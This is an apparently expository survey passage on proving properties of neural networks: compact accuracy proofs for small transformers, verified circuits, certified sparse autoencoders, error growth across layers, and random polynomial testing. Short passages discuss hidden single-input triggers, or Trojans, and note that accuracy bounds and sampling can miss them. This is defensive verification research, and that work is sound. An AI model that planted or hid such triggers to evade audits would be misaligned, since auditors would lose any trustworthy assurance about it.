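The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network gives each of the 64 possible answers a score and picks the highest. It has one attention layer and no ReLUs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average the copies are right on 99.92% of all inputs.

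One formula describes nearly everything the network does. Leaving out some small effects of position, the score of answer j for the input t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ is

w₁V(t₁, j) + w₂V(t₂, j) + w₃V(t₃, j) + w₄V(t₄, j) + D(t₄, j).

Here V(t, j) is the amount the number t would add to the score of j if t got all the attention, and D is a small extra term that depends on the last number. The attention weights w₁ to w₄ are the shares of attention each number gets, and they add up to 1. Softmax makes wᵢ proportional to e^(A(t₄, tᵢ)). A, V and D are tables that anyone can compute from the trained weights.

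Gross and colleagues found that A rises by about 1.24 each time tᵢ goes up by 1, and hardly depends on t₄. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. In V, almost every number above 6 adds more to its own score than to any other. So the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. On the input 10, 50, 49, 20, for example, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest.

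### Turning the explanation into a theorem

The theorem that Gross and colleagues prove has the form

accuracy over all inputs ≥ b,

where b is a number such as 0.95. The proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and returns b. The other is a written argument that, for any weights at all, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. Running the program on a trained network completes the proof, and Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

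The explanation guides the design of the program, but the written argument doesn't depend on the explanation being true. If a network works differently, the program returns a number that is low but still correct. A wrong guess about a netlist is harmless for the same reason.

Gross and colleagues' program replaces the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out with whatever values would hurt accuracy most, so the accuracy that remains is a guaranteed minimum. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by replacing those parts with zeros or averages instead and checking whether the network still works.

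Some proofs about a network's accuracy require no understanding of its mechanism. Brute force runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations. A bound of "at least 0%" takes no computation, but it is true of every network, so researchers call it vacuous. Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that running an accurate network on half the inputs proves a lower bound of about 50%. An explanation is useful for the proof only if it gives a higher bound than this partial check for the same amount of computation.

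### Why three different numbers are enough

Gross and colleagues' cubic proof is the best compromise between length and accuracy. It takes about 2^25 operations and proves an accuracy of 0.953 on average. Brute force could check about four of the 16.8 million inputs with that many operations.

The saving comes from the way attention averages. Take an input m, x, y, q, where m is the largest number and q is the last, and pick a wrong answer j. Let v(t) = V(t, j) − V(t, m), which is how much the number t favours j over the right answer, and let e(t) be its attention before softmax divides by the total. The attention layer then favours j over m by

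S(x, y) = (N + v(x)e(x) + v(y)e(y)) / (Z + e(x) + e(y)),

where N and Z collect the terms from m and q. Now split N and Z in half, giving one half to x and the other to y. The first part of the fraction becomes

(N/2 + v(x)e(x)) / (Z/2 + e(x)) = S(x, x),

and the second becomes S(y, y) in the same way. S(x, y) is therefore a weighted average of S(x, x) and S(y, y), so it can't exceed the larger of them. The extra term D depends only on q, so it is the same in all three cases. If the network is right on m, x, x, q and on m, y, y, q, it must also be right on m, x, y, q.

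The program therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The order of the numbers has a small effect, so the program assumes the worst order. This leaves about 179,000 combinations to check. The rest of the saving comes from computing tables such as A, V and D once instead of running the whole network each time. The proof is called cubic because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here, 64 possible numbers).

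The bound is lower than the true accuracy because one failed check rules out many inputs. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the check fails whenever another number is 49. Of the 7,651 inputs with that largest and last number, the proof can't cover the 300 that contain a 49, even though the network may get most of them right.

### Cheaper proofs with weaker bounds

To do better than the cubic proof, the program has to consider two numbers at a time instead of three, which takes more knowledge of the mechanism. For example, numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so the program can treat them as a group and assume the input contains whichever would do the most harm. It also bounds several terms separately, even though they depend on some of the same numbers.

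Separate worst cases can contradict each other. Suppose the program needs the smallest value of f + g, where f = −10y, g = 10y + z, y is 0 or 1, and z is 0 or 0.1. The true minimum is 0. But f is smallest when y is 1 and g is smallest when y is 0, so adding the separate minima gives −10. The program can avoid this by first moving the average of g over z, which is 10y + 0.05, from g to f. The minima are then 0.05 and −0.05, and their sum is 0. In the subcubic proof, this rearrangement doubled the bound:

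| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Subcubic | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Subcubic, with simplified versions of A and D | 2^21 | 0.610 |
| Subcubic, without the rearrangement | 2^21 | 0.349 |

A network that always answered 63 would be right on about 6% of inputs, so even the weakest of these bounds is informative.

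The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 20 numbers, which gives 2^120 possible inputs, compared with 2^128 for a 64-bit adder. Brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as were used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% on average.

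### Errors without structure

The shortest proofs have a problem that probably gets worse in larger networks. The attention table A is the product of four matrices of trained weights. Each consists of one main pattern, which the explanation covers, and a small remainder that looks like noise. In the real network, the remainders mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied. The program could prove this by multiplying the full matrices, but that requires the operations a short proof is meant to avoid. Otherwise it has to bound each remainder separately and allow for the worst possible combination. When Gross and colleagues did this, the bound on the error in A was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became vacuous.

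Each entry in a product of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms have size 1 and random signs, the sum is typically about √32, or 5.7, but in the worst case it is 32. After three multiplications in a row, the worst case is roughly 180 times the typical one.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. Gross gave Filan the example of random vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are nearly always close to perpendicular. Proving this for a particular set means checking every pair, and a much faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. Gross suggests changing the network, either by training it to suppress the noise or by replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. This could make proofs easier, but they would apply to the altered network rather than the original.

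### Accuracy is weaker than equivalence

Unlike an equivalence proof, a bound of 0.953 leaves 4.7% of inputs unproved, or about 790,000 of the 16.8 million. The networks get only about 13,000 wrong on average, but the proof doesn't identify which of the 790,000 those are.

For the other inputs, the cubic proof establishes that the network's top answer is the largest number, so it proves Top-1 equivalence on part of the domain. If the network makes mistakes, no method could extend the proof to the whole domain, because Top-1 equivalence doesn't hold there.

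This matters most for rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that works on a single input. Such a trigger would hardly change the accuracy, and its input could be among those for which the proof doesn't establish correctness. Gross told Filan that the same proof strategy can give some inputs more weight, or try to show that no bad input exists, but that the bounds might get much worse.

Like most proofs about networks, the written argument assumes real-number arithmetic, not floating point. Gross and colleagues describe how to bound the difference but leave that to future work. The argument was also done on paper rather than in a proof assistant, so it lacks the machine-checked certificates that SAT solvers can provide.

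### Addition as a numerical integral

The network for finding the largest number has no ReLUs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Its attention is fixed, so the main computation is in a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Earlier researchers had found that the network represents the two numbers as angles and that this layer doubles an angle, but they had confirmed the doubling only by running every input.

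Yip and colleagues worked out how the layer does it. For each of a few frequencies k, which are multiples of 2π/59, the neurons together approximate an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, so adding it to the score of each answer c raises the correct answer's score the most. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the estimate of the area under the curve. Its incoming weights determine the angle φ at which it measures the curve's height, and the overall size of its weights determines the rectangle's width.

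This explanation gives an error bound without running the network on any input. Yip and colleagues write ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2. The x/2 part is linear and easy to describe, so they bound only the |x|/2 part. For that part, the curve's height changes by at most 2 per unit of angle, which limits how far each rectangle's area can be from the true area. The sum of these limits depends only on the neurons' angles and widths, not on a, b or c, so it covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

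The proved error bound for the four main frequencies is between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual error is only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues count any bound below 100% as non-vacuous, but they also report a naive bound of 85%, so the improvement is modest for some frequencies. In other networks where the same mechanism was clearly present, the median bound was 40%. The bound is loose partly because of cancellation again. Areas with too many rectangles partly offset areas with too few, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this efficiently.

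The result is also only about the output of the ReLU layer. It doesn't guarantee that the network gets any particular sum right.

### Rearranging five objects

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives accuracy bounds for networks with ReLUs. These networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that combines them. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

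Two earlier studies had given different explanations of how such networks work. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. In an idealised version of the network, the score of answer z for inputs x and y depends only on

x⁻¹ · z · y⁻¹,

where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. If z is the right answer, x · y, this product leaves all five objects where they are. The same 120 products occur for every input, so the right answer always leads by the same margin. A single run of the idealised network is enough to measure it.

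The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones on each input. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also give the right answer.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 trained networks, and the program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. Roughly half the bounds were near 100%, and the other half were at 0%. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. A program based on one of the earlier explanations, which relies on groups of rearrangements called cosets, gave only vacuous bounds.

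When Wu and colleagues looked at the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't match the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons that the explanation required. Among the 55 networks with no such mismatch, the average bound was 91.7%.

Ordinary tests can miss this kind of error. Earlier researchers had tested the coset explanation by altering parts of a network and watching how its behaviour changed. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results still supported it.

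### An attempt on a language model

In all of these cases, people had to design each task's proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes a general recipe based on a crosscoder, a kind of replacement network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features. The recipe first calculates how well the model would perform if the crosscoder's description were exact, then bounds how far the real model can depart from that description.

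The second step goes layer by layer. If the description of one layer is off by at most ε, and the next layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor of K, then the error after that layer is at most

Kε + the new error in that layer.

With K = 3 and a new error of 0.1 in each layer, the bound grows from 0.1 after the first layer to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 after the next three.

Some of the new error comes from features that affect the same ReLU. If one feature adds 1 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 1, the neuron outputs ReLU(0) = 0. Treating the features separately gives ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron on average. Penalising such overlaps during training raised that share to 80%, but also increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%.

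The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The bound was non-vacuous within a single ReLU layer but vacuous for the whole model. Even a successful proof of this kind would cover the model's performance only on a fixed dataset, not on every possible text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) get guarantees for parts of pretrained models by covering only the neighbourhood of given inputs.

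### Do proofs about tiny networks matter?

One objection is that these networks are too small for the proofs to matter. Each does a task that a line or two of mathematics can define, and in most cases a computer can try every input. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, shares some of this doubt. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", but describes the work as a useful springboard.

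Gross and colleagues reply that proof length is mainly a way to measure understanding. A brute-force proof is perfectly accurate but explains nothing. If a much shorter proof gives nearly the same bound, the explanation behind it must have captured something real about the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats such proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Gross sees another use for proofs if AI systems start to produce explanations automatically, because an explanation that merely looks convincing would not count as a proof.

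Some evidence supports this reply. Across the 151 networks that find the largest number, some of the short proofs gave tighter bounds when the attention table was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. The work on rearrangements is stronger evidence, because its failed proofs exposed gaps that ordinary tests had missed.

But the measure also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Rearranging f and g doubled the subcubic bound, from 0.349 to 0.702, without making the proof noticeably longer. Gross and colleagues estimate that it left about the same amount of the network unexplained. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but don't treat a vacuous bound as strong evidence against one.

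So the reply works well for comparing explanations of small networks, but it doesn't provide the missing guarantees that the objection is about. It also works less well once every bound is vacuous, since two explanations that both prove "at least 0%" get the same grade. Bounds for whole language models are currently vacuous, so *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* compares the error terms inside individual layers instead.

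## What can be proved about parts of a network, and do the parts add up?

Nobody has a useful bound for a whole language model yet, so some researchers try to prove smaller claims about its parts. They may try to prove that a circuit, a small subgraph of the network, reproduces what the full network does, or that a replacement network closely imitates one layer. Verifiers can prove both kinds of claim for inputs near given ones. Combining the proofs is harder than in hardware, because small errors can grow from one layer to the next.

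### How researchers test a network circuit

To test a network circuit, researchers keep its neurons running and patch all the others, meaning they fix them to values that don't depend on the input. They then compare the reduced network's outputs with those of the full network on some sample inputs.

The simplest choice is to patch with zeros, but the neuron may never output zero. If a neuron's output is always between 5 and 6, it carries almost no information about the input, yet setting it to 0 could ruin the result. Other researchers patch with the neuron's average activation, or with its activation on another input.

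The test covers only the sampled inputs, whichever patch is used. For example, suppose someone claims that the first neuron alone computes the output of the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. With the second neuron patched to 0, the circuit is exactly right at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, but at x = −0.5 it outputs 0 instead of −0.5.

### Verifying the circuit over a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. Let f be the full network, f_C the circuit with everything else patched to fixed values, and Z a region of inputs, such as small boxes around a few images. Their first guarantee is

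for all z in Z, |f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ.

This is ε-equivalence with the tolerance written as δ, so the verifier α,β-CROWN can check it by joining the full network and the circuit into one network.

The second guarantee fixes the circuit's input at one image x and varies the patch, letting the removed neurons take any activations that the full network could produce on inputs in the region. In the joined network, the full copy now receives an input z from the region while the circuit receives x, and extra wires carry the removed neurons' activations from the full copy into the circuit. With a third copy, the verifier can vary both the circuit's input and the patch.

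The removed neurons are similar to the side inputs of a recovered hardware module. But the hardware formula is satisfied if the module works under some setting of the side inputs, even if the chip never produces that setting. This guarantee requires the circuit to work under every setting of the removed neurons that the network produces in the region.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and go through its components from the last layer to the first. They remove a component whenever the guarantee still holds without it. For comparison, they run the same search with a check on sampled inputs in place of the verifier. The components are single neurons in a network for handwritten digits and convolutional filters in the other three, which process small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet).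 The table gives averages for the first guarantee:

| Network | Components | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, verified | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| Digits | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
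| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

All of the verified circuits held across the region by construction, because the search never removes a component without a proof. Requiring a proof added few components, at most about three on average.

The comparison is a little unfair to sampling. Each search used three images of the same class (or three runway images), and the sampled version checked only those. Also checking thousands of points from the surrounding boxes would probably have worked better, though it still couldn't have guaranteed anything.

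For the three classifiers, the guarantee also covers only the score of the correct class, which may be off by 2 for the digits and photographs and by 5 for the traffic signs. The other scores can change by any amount, so the circuit might choose a different class from the network. Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition on the digit network that concerns the choice of class directly, requiring the winning class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, however much the scores change. Smaller circuits met this condition. The sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and held in 73% of cases, while the verified ones averaged 12.0 neurons.

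The results depend heavily on the size of the region. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.005, 46% of the sampled circuits held, but none did at 0.05. Over the same range, the verified circuits grew from 14.5 of the network's 34 neurons to 28.8, or 85%. A circuit that large explains little, because it is nearly the whole network.

Even 0.05 is a small change when pixels range from 0 to 1. Covering every possible image with boxes 0.02 wide, the size used in the table, would take 50^784, or about 10^1332, boxes. Each search also produces its own circuit, so the hundred circuits for the digit network are separate local explanations, and none is guaranteed to work in another circuit's region.

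Results for the second guarantee were similar. Circuits found with zero or average patching met it in 33% to 63% of the checks that finished, and the verified circuits always met it. For CIFAR-10, verified circuits took 90 minutes each and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, under a much tighter tolerance of 0.1.

### How small is the smallest circuit?

People want small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "cannot be made smaller" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network computes

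ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x.

Removing any one of the three terms changes the function, so a search that removes one component at a time stops immediately and returns the whole network. But removing both ReLUs together leaves x, which is the same function the whole network computes.

They distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, from weakest to strongest:

- quasi-minimal: removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit
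- locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it
- subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it
- cardinally minimal: no working circuit in the network has fewer components.

The last two differ when a network computes the same thing in two ways. Suppose one component outputs b, another a and a third a ⊕ b. The second and third together give b, since a ⊕ (a ⊕ b) = b, and neither gives b alone, so this pair is subset-minimal. But the first component gives b by itself.

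The one-at-a-time search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components is safe in this sense when a circuit must meet both guarantees at once, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from two inputs could also have come from a single input. Real networks can easily violate the last condition. For example, ReLU(x) outputs 1 at x = 1 and ReLU(−x) outputs 1 at x = −1, but no single input makes both neurons output 1.

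Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard it is to find small circuits at all, in ordinary layered networks with single neurons as the components. Given one input and a size limit, deciding whether some circuit within the limit gives the same output as the network is NP-complete. The certificate is the circuit itself, since anyone can run it on the input and compare. If the circuit has to work on every input, the question becomes

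∃C ∀x: f_C(x) = f(x).

This problem has the same form as the hardware formula for side inputs, with one bit per neuron that selects whether to keep it. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems with this "there exists, for all" form, which researchers believe is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit requires a proof about all inputs.

The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest is acceptable. Quasi-minimal circuits, however, are easy to find for a given input. Suppose neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, which can be any order. The output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron makes it wrong. Binary search finds such a point in about ten runs for a network of 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit contains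 one necessary neuron but may also contain hundreds of unnecessary ones.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why interpretability researchers often find circuits that look convincing on the inputs used to find them, but may contain many useless parts or fail on other inputs. Popular search methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can have these flaws.

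This is again a worst-case result, and solvers do handle the side-input formula for real hardware modules. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the experiments so far are evidence against it.

A circuit can also depend too heavily on the examples used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeat the search many times, deleting examples at random, and keep the components that nearly always appear. Suppose each run deletes each example with 90% probability, and a component appears in more than 95% of runs. Changing five examples can affect at most 41% of runs, because all five are missing from the other 59% (0.9^5). The component therefore still appears in a majority of runs, at least 54%.

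This method only has to run the network, so Anani and colleagues could use it on the language model GPT-2 Small. It guarantees, with high confidence, that the search would pick the same components if the examples were slightly different. It does not guarantee that those components compute what the network computes.

### Certifying replacement networks in language models

Interpretability researchers who study language models mostly work with replacement networks, because single neurons respond to too many unrelated things. Between layers, the model's state at a given word is a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2). A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and uses them to approximately reconstruct the original numbers. A transcoder also produces sparse features, but uses them to approximate the output of the model's neurons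 in one layer. People then label the features and read them as a description of what the model is doing.

That description is only reliable if the replacement behaves like the part it stands for. Ladner and Althoff define this as δ-equivalence. For a region H of model states, they require that

for all h in H, every entry of h − SAE(h) is between −δ and δ,

where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. For a transcoder, the difference is between its output and the output of the layer it imitates.

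The region H is built from versions of one sentence, made by replacing some of its words with synonyms or rephrasing it. The model's state is recorded at one chosen word in each version, and H is the smallest box that contains all of these states. A verifier gives an upper limit on the true error in the box, and an attack that searches for bad points gives a lower limit. The computation for one sentence and one layer typically takes 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

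In GPT-2, the autoencoder at layer 1 is typically δ-equivalent with δ below 1. Ladner and Althoff note that rewording the input sentence changes the model's state by similar amounts, so even this is a substantial error. The gap grows so much in later layers that they doubt the features still have a meaningful interpretation. The errors found by attack grow too, so the verifier's looseness isn't the only cause. The researchers found the same trend in versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

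The boxes make this result harder to interpret. A box in 768 dimensions contains many combinations of values that no sentence would produce, and some of the worst errors may occur at those combinations. Ladner and Althoff also draw a new box at each layer, so some of the growth could come from larger boxes rather than worse autoencoders. Yet a rewording nobody tried may still produce values outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply.

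Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This made the certified bound about 90% tighter, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which should make the description easier to read.

Despite this improvement, the bound is still loose. Its median after retraining was about 50, while a typical box extends only 0.7 from its centre. In much smaller boxes, extending 0.01 from the centre, retraining raised the autoencoder's median bound from 11 to 30. Retraining seems to trade accuracy close to the sentence itself for smaller errors further away.

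The verifier can also prove that a feature stays in the top 20 everywhere in the box. It calculates the range of every feature over the box, and the proof succeeds if fewer than 20 other features can reach the lowest value of the feature being tested. Only 2 to 3 of the top 20 features passed this test, even after retraining.

That low number may be due to the language model rather than the autoencoder, because the language model is itself sensitive to small rewordings. If the model's computation changes, the features of a faithful replacement should change too. Stable features alone would also prove little, since an autoencoder that always activated the same 20 features would get a perfect score and describe nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore require δ-equivalence as well.

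A small δ isn't enough for a safety check either. The replacement may have no feature for what an auditor is looking for, in which case the description will omit it, however accurate the reconstruction is.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

An engineer can swap any number of modules in a logic circuit for equivalent ones without changing anything else.

Replacing the layers of a network with δ-equivalent copies is different, because errors can grow as they do in the crosscoder bound. Let F be an original layer and G its replacement, and suppose the error before this layer is e, so the original network has reached the state h and the replaced one the state g, with |h − g| ≤ e. If F magnifies differences by at most a factor L, then

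|F(h) − G(g)| ≤ |F(h) − F(g)| + |F(g) − G(g)| ≤ Le + δ.

Starting with no error, the bound is δ after one layer, δ(1 + L) after two and δ(1 + L + L²) after three. After m layers it is

δ(L^m − 1)/(L − 1),

or mδ if L = 1. For δ = 0.01, L = 2 and m = 10, this gives 0.01 × 1,023 = 10.23. To bring the final bound down to 0.01, each layer would need a δ of about 0.00001. In logic δ is 0, so the bound is 0 for any L and any number of layers.

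Without more information about the layers, no better bound is possible. If every original layer computes 2x and every replacement computes 2x + 0.01, the error after ten layers is exactly 10.23.

The argument also assumes that the replacement is accurate at g, the state that the replaced network has reached. A certificate for one layer covers only the states inside a box. If the accumulated error pushes g out of that box, neither the certificate nor the formula applies.

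Errors also accumulate if we measure how often the parts match instead of how closely. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) considers an interpretation in which each component behaves as described on all but a fraction ε₀ of inputs. These fractions can add up, as they would with approximate merges in SAT sweeping, so the first i components together can fail to match on up to a fraction iε₀ of inputs. The paper therefore recommends testing the first i components as a unit as well as each one alone.

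### When the real error is smaller

In practice, the error is often much smaller than the bound. It reaches the bound only if each layer's error points in the direction that the next layer magnifies most. Suppose each layer turns (x, y) into (2x, y/2). Its L is 2, because it doubles any error in x. But if the replacements are wrong only in y, each layer halves the error it receives, and after ten layers with δ = 0.01 the total error is at most 0.02.

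Errors in a neuron's many inputs also tend to cancel, but this is hard to prove without a lot of computation, as with the transformer that finds the largest number.

Not every error matters at the end, either. An error of 0.1 can't change a classifier's choice when the winning score leads by 3.

### Keeping the amplification low

The bound is so sensitive to L that lowering L can help more than making the replacements more accurate. With δ = 0.01 and ten layers, lowering L from 2 to 1.1 reduces the bound from 10.23 to 0.16. If L is below 1, each layer shrinks the errors from earlier layers, and the total error stays below δ/(1 − L) however many layers there are.

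Each block in a language model adds its output to the state it received, so the new state is h + B(h). This helps keep L small, because if B multiplies differences by at most 0.1, L is at most 1.1. Nothing in ordinary training keeps B's factor that small, but developers could penalise large amplification during training or limit the weights directly.

They can't push this too far without harming the model. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, so a useful model has to turn some small differences in its input into large differences in its output. It may be more realistic to look for a low L only in the region being checked, because many neurons are off throughout a small region and pass on no error.

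Digital hardware avoids the problem by removing errors at every step. Voltages on a chip are never exact, but each gate treats a slightly low 1 as a 1 and outputs a clean 1. A quantised network can also remove small errors by rounding its activations, but an error that pushes a value across a rounding threshold becomes a full quantisation step. Chip designers keep voltages away from such thresholds, while a trained network's values can fall anywhere before rounding.

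Ladner and Althoff propose linking the layers without multiplying amplification factors. They would define a box of states for each block of the language model and prove that every state in one box leads to a state in the next. If each replacement is also accurate throughout its own box, the certificates cover the whole model for the chosen sentence and its rewordings. They haven't managed this yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes they can verify are about five times too small. A larger box is harder to verify and may make the next box too small, so they suggest also retraining parts of the language model, in which case the proof would apply to the retrained model.

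A complete chain of boxes would justify reading the features at any layer, because each replacement would receive states from the original model. Researchers who trace a circuit through several replacements often run them in sequence, so each receives the previous one's errors. They would still need a bound on how those errors grow.

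## Can sampling or a probability bound replace a proof?

When two functions are too large for a proof, an engineer can still run both on random inputs and compare the outputs. If the outputs always match, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how often the functions can disagree. That bound is enough for some purposes, but it is nearly useless for finding a hidden trigger.

### What a clean sample proves

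Let p be the disagreement rate, the probability that two functions differ on an input drawn from a stated distribution. One random input shows no difference with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all show none with probability

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability is less than δ. After n samples with no disagreement, we can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that

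p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

The confidence level describes the method's reliability. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean result would occur less than a fraction δ of the time. For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so a million clean samples give a limit of about 3 × 10^−6.

The size of the functions and how they work don't matter, so a million samples are as informative about a language model as about an adder. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999999% takes only about seven times as many samples, but lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many.

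If the inputs are uniformly random 64-bit values, a rate of 3 × 10^−6 still allows about 5.5 × 10^13 bad inputs out of 2^64. Lowering the limit to less than one bad input would take about 5.5 × 10^19 samples, three times the number of possible inputs. Testing every input once would take less work and would be a proof.

If a Trojan activates only on one exact 64-bit value, the bound of 3 × 10^−6 is still correct, since the true rate is about 5 × 10^−20. But a million samples will almost never include that value, so the bound doesn't help find the Trojan.

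The samples also have to be fresh. If engineers fix every disagreement they find and then rerun the same inputs, a clean result is no evidence about other inputs. Searches for circuits in a network have this weakness when they reuse a few sample images. The probability bound also applies only to the distribution that the samples came from, so a test on random pixels is little evidence about photographs.

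### When one random test is almost a proof

Random tests are far more powerful for polynomials. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d and so has at most d roots. In arithmetic modulo a prime q, there are only q points, so the two polynomials agree on at most a fraction d/q of them.

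The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. In the version in the University of Washington's *Lecture 14*, P is a nonzero polynomial of degree d, and each variable gets a random value from a set S. Then

Pr[P = 0] ≤ d/|S|.

The proof is by induction on the number of variables. When P is written in powers of its first variable x, the coefficient Q of the highest power, xⁱ, contains only the other variables and has degree at most d − i. By the induction hypothesis, random values for those variables make Q 0 with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If Q isn't 0, P becomes a polynomial of degree i in x alone, and a random x makes it 0 with probability at most i/|S|. P is therefore 0 with probability at most the sum of these two bounds, d/|S|.

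With d = 64 and the prime q = 2^61 − 1, one random test misses a difference between two polynomials with probability at most about 64/2^61 = 2^−55, or 3 × 10^−17. Two tests both miss it with probability at most about 2^−110. The million clean samples were consistent with trillions of exceptions, but passing one of these tests is strong evidence that the polynomials are identical.

*The curious history of the Schwartz-Zippel lemma* (2009) contrasts this bound with a weaker one, dn/|S|, that also grows with the number of variables n. With 64 variables, even the weaker bound is about 2^−49.

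These probabilities come from the checker's random choice of points, so they hold for every pair of polynomials, including pairs chosen by a malicious designer. But the designer must not be able to predict the points. If the checker always tested x = 5, it would miss a difference of x − 5.

### Turning decision diagrams into polynomials

Blum, Chandra and Wegman (1980), in *Equivalence of Free Boolean Graphs can be Decided Probabilistically in Polynomial Time*, applied random testing to BDDs in which different paths may test the variables in different orders, but no path tests the same variable twice. Without a fixed order, one function can have several diagrams, so comparing them node by node no longer works.

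Random bits would not work either, because two diagrams may differ on just one input. MIT's *Recitation 12* explains how to turn each diagram into a polynomial instead:

1. Give the top node the polynomial 1.
2. At a node that tests x, multiply by x along the branch for x = 1 and by 1 − x along the branch for x = 0.
3. Where several branches meet, add their polynomials.

The polynomial that reaches output 1 represents the whole diagram. When its inputs are bits, it equals the Boolean function, but it is also defined for all other numbers.

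For the carry bit g and the wrong guess h = (a AND b) OR c, the polynomials are

g = ab + ac + bc − 2abc and h = ab + c − abc.

Their difference is

h − g = c(1 − a)(1 − b).

When a, b and c are bits, this difference is 1 at the earlier counterexample, a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, and 0 at the other seven inputs. Modulo 101, it is 0 only if c is 0 or if a or b is 1, so it is nonzero at 100³ of the 101³ points, or 97% of them. At a = 5, b = 7, c = 2, for example, g is 20 and h is 68.

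After the conversion, a single bad input produces a difference at nearly every point in the space. This also holds for a trigger that needs one exact 64-bit value. The difference is then a product of 64 factors, each of the form x or 1 − x, so a random test modulo 2^61 − 1 misses it with probability at most 2^−55.

For each test, the checker picks a number for each variable and works down through the diagram once. It never has to write out the polynomials, which could have exponentially many terms.

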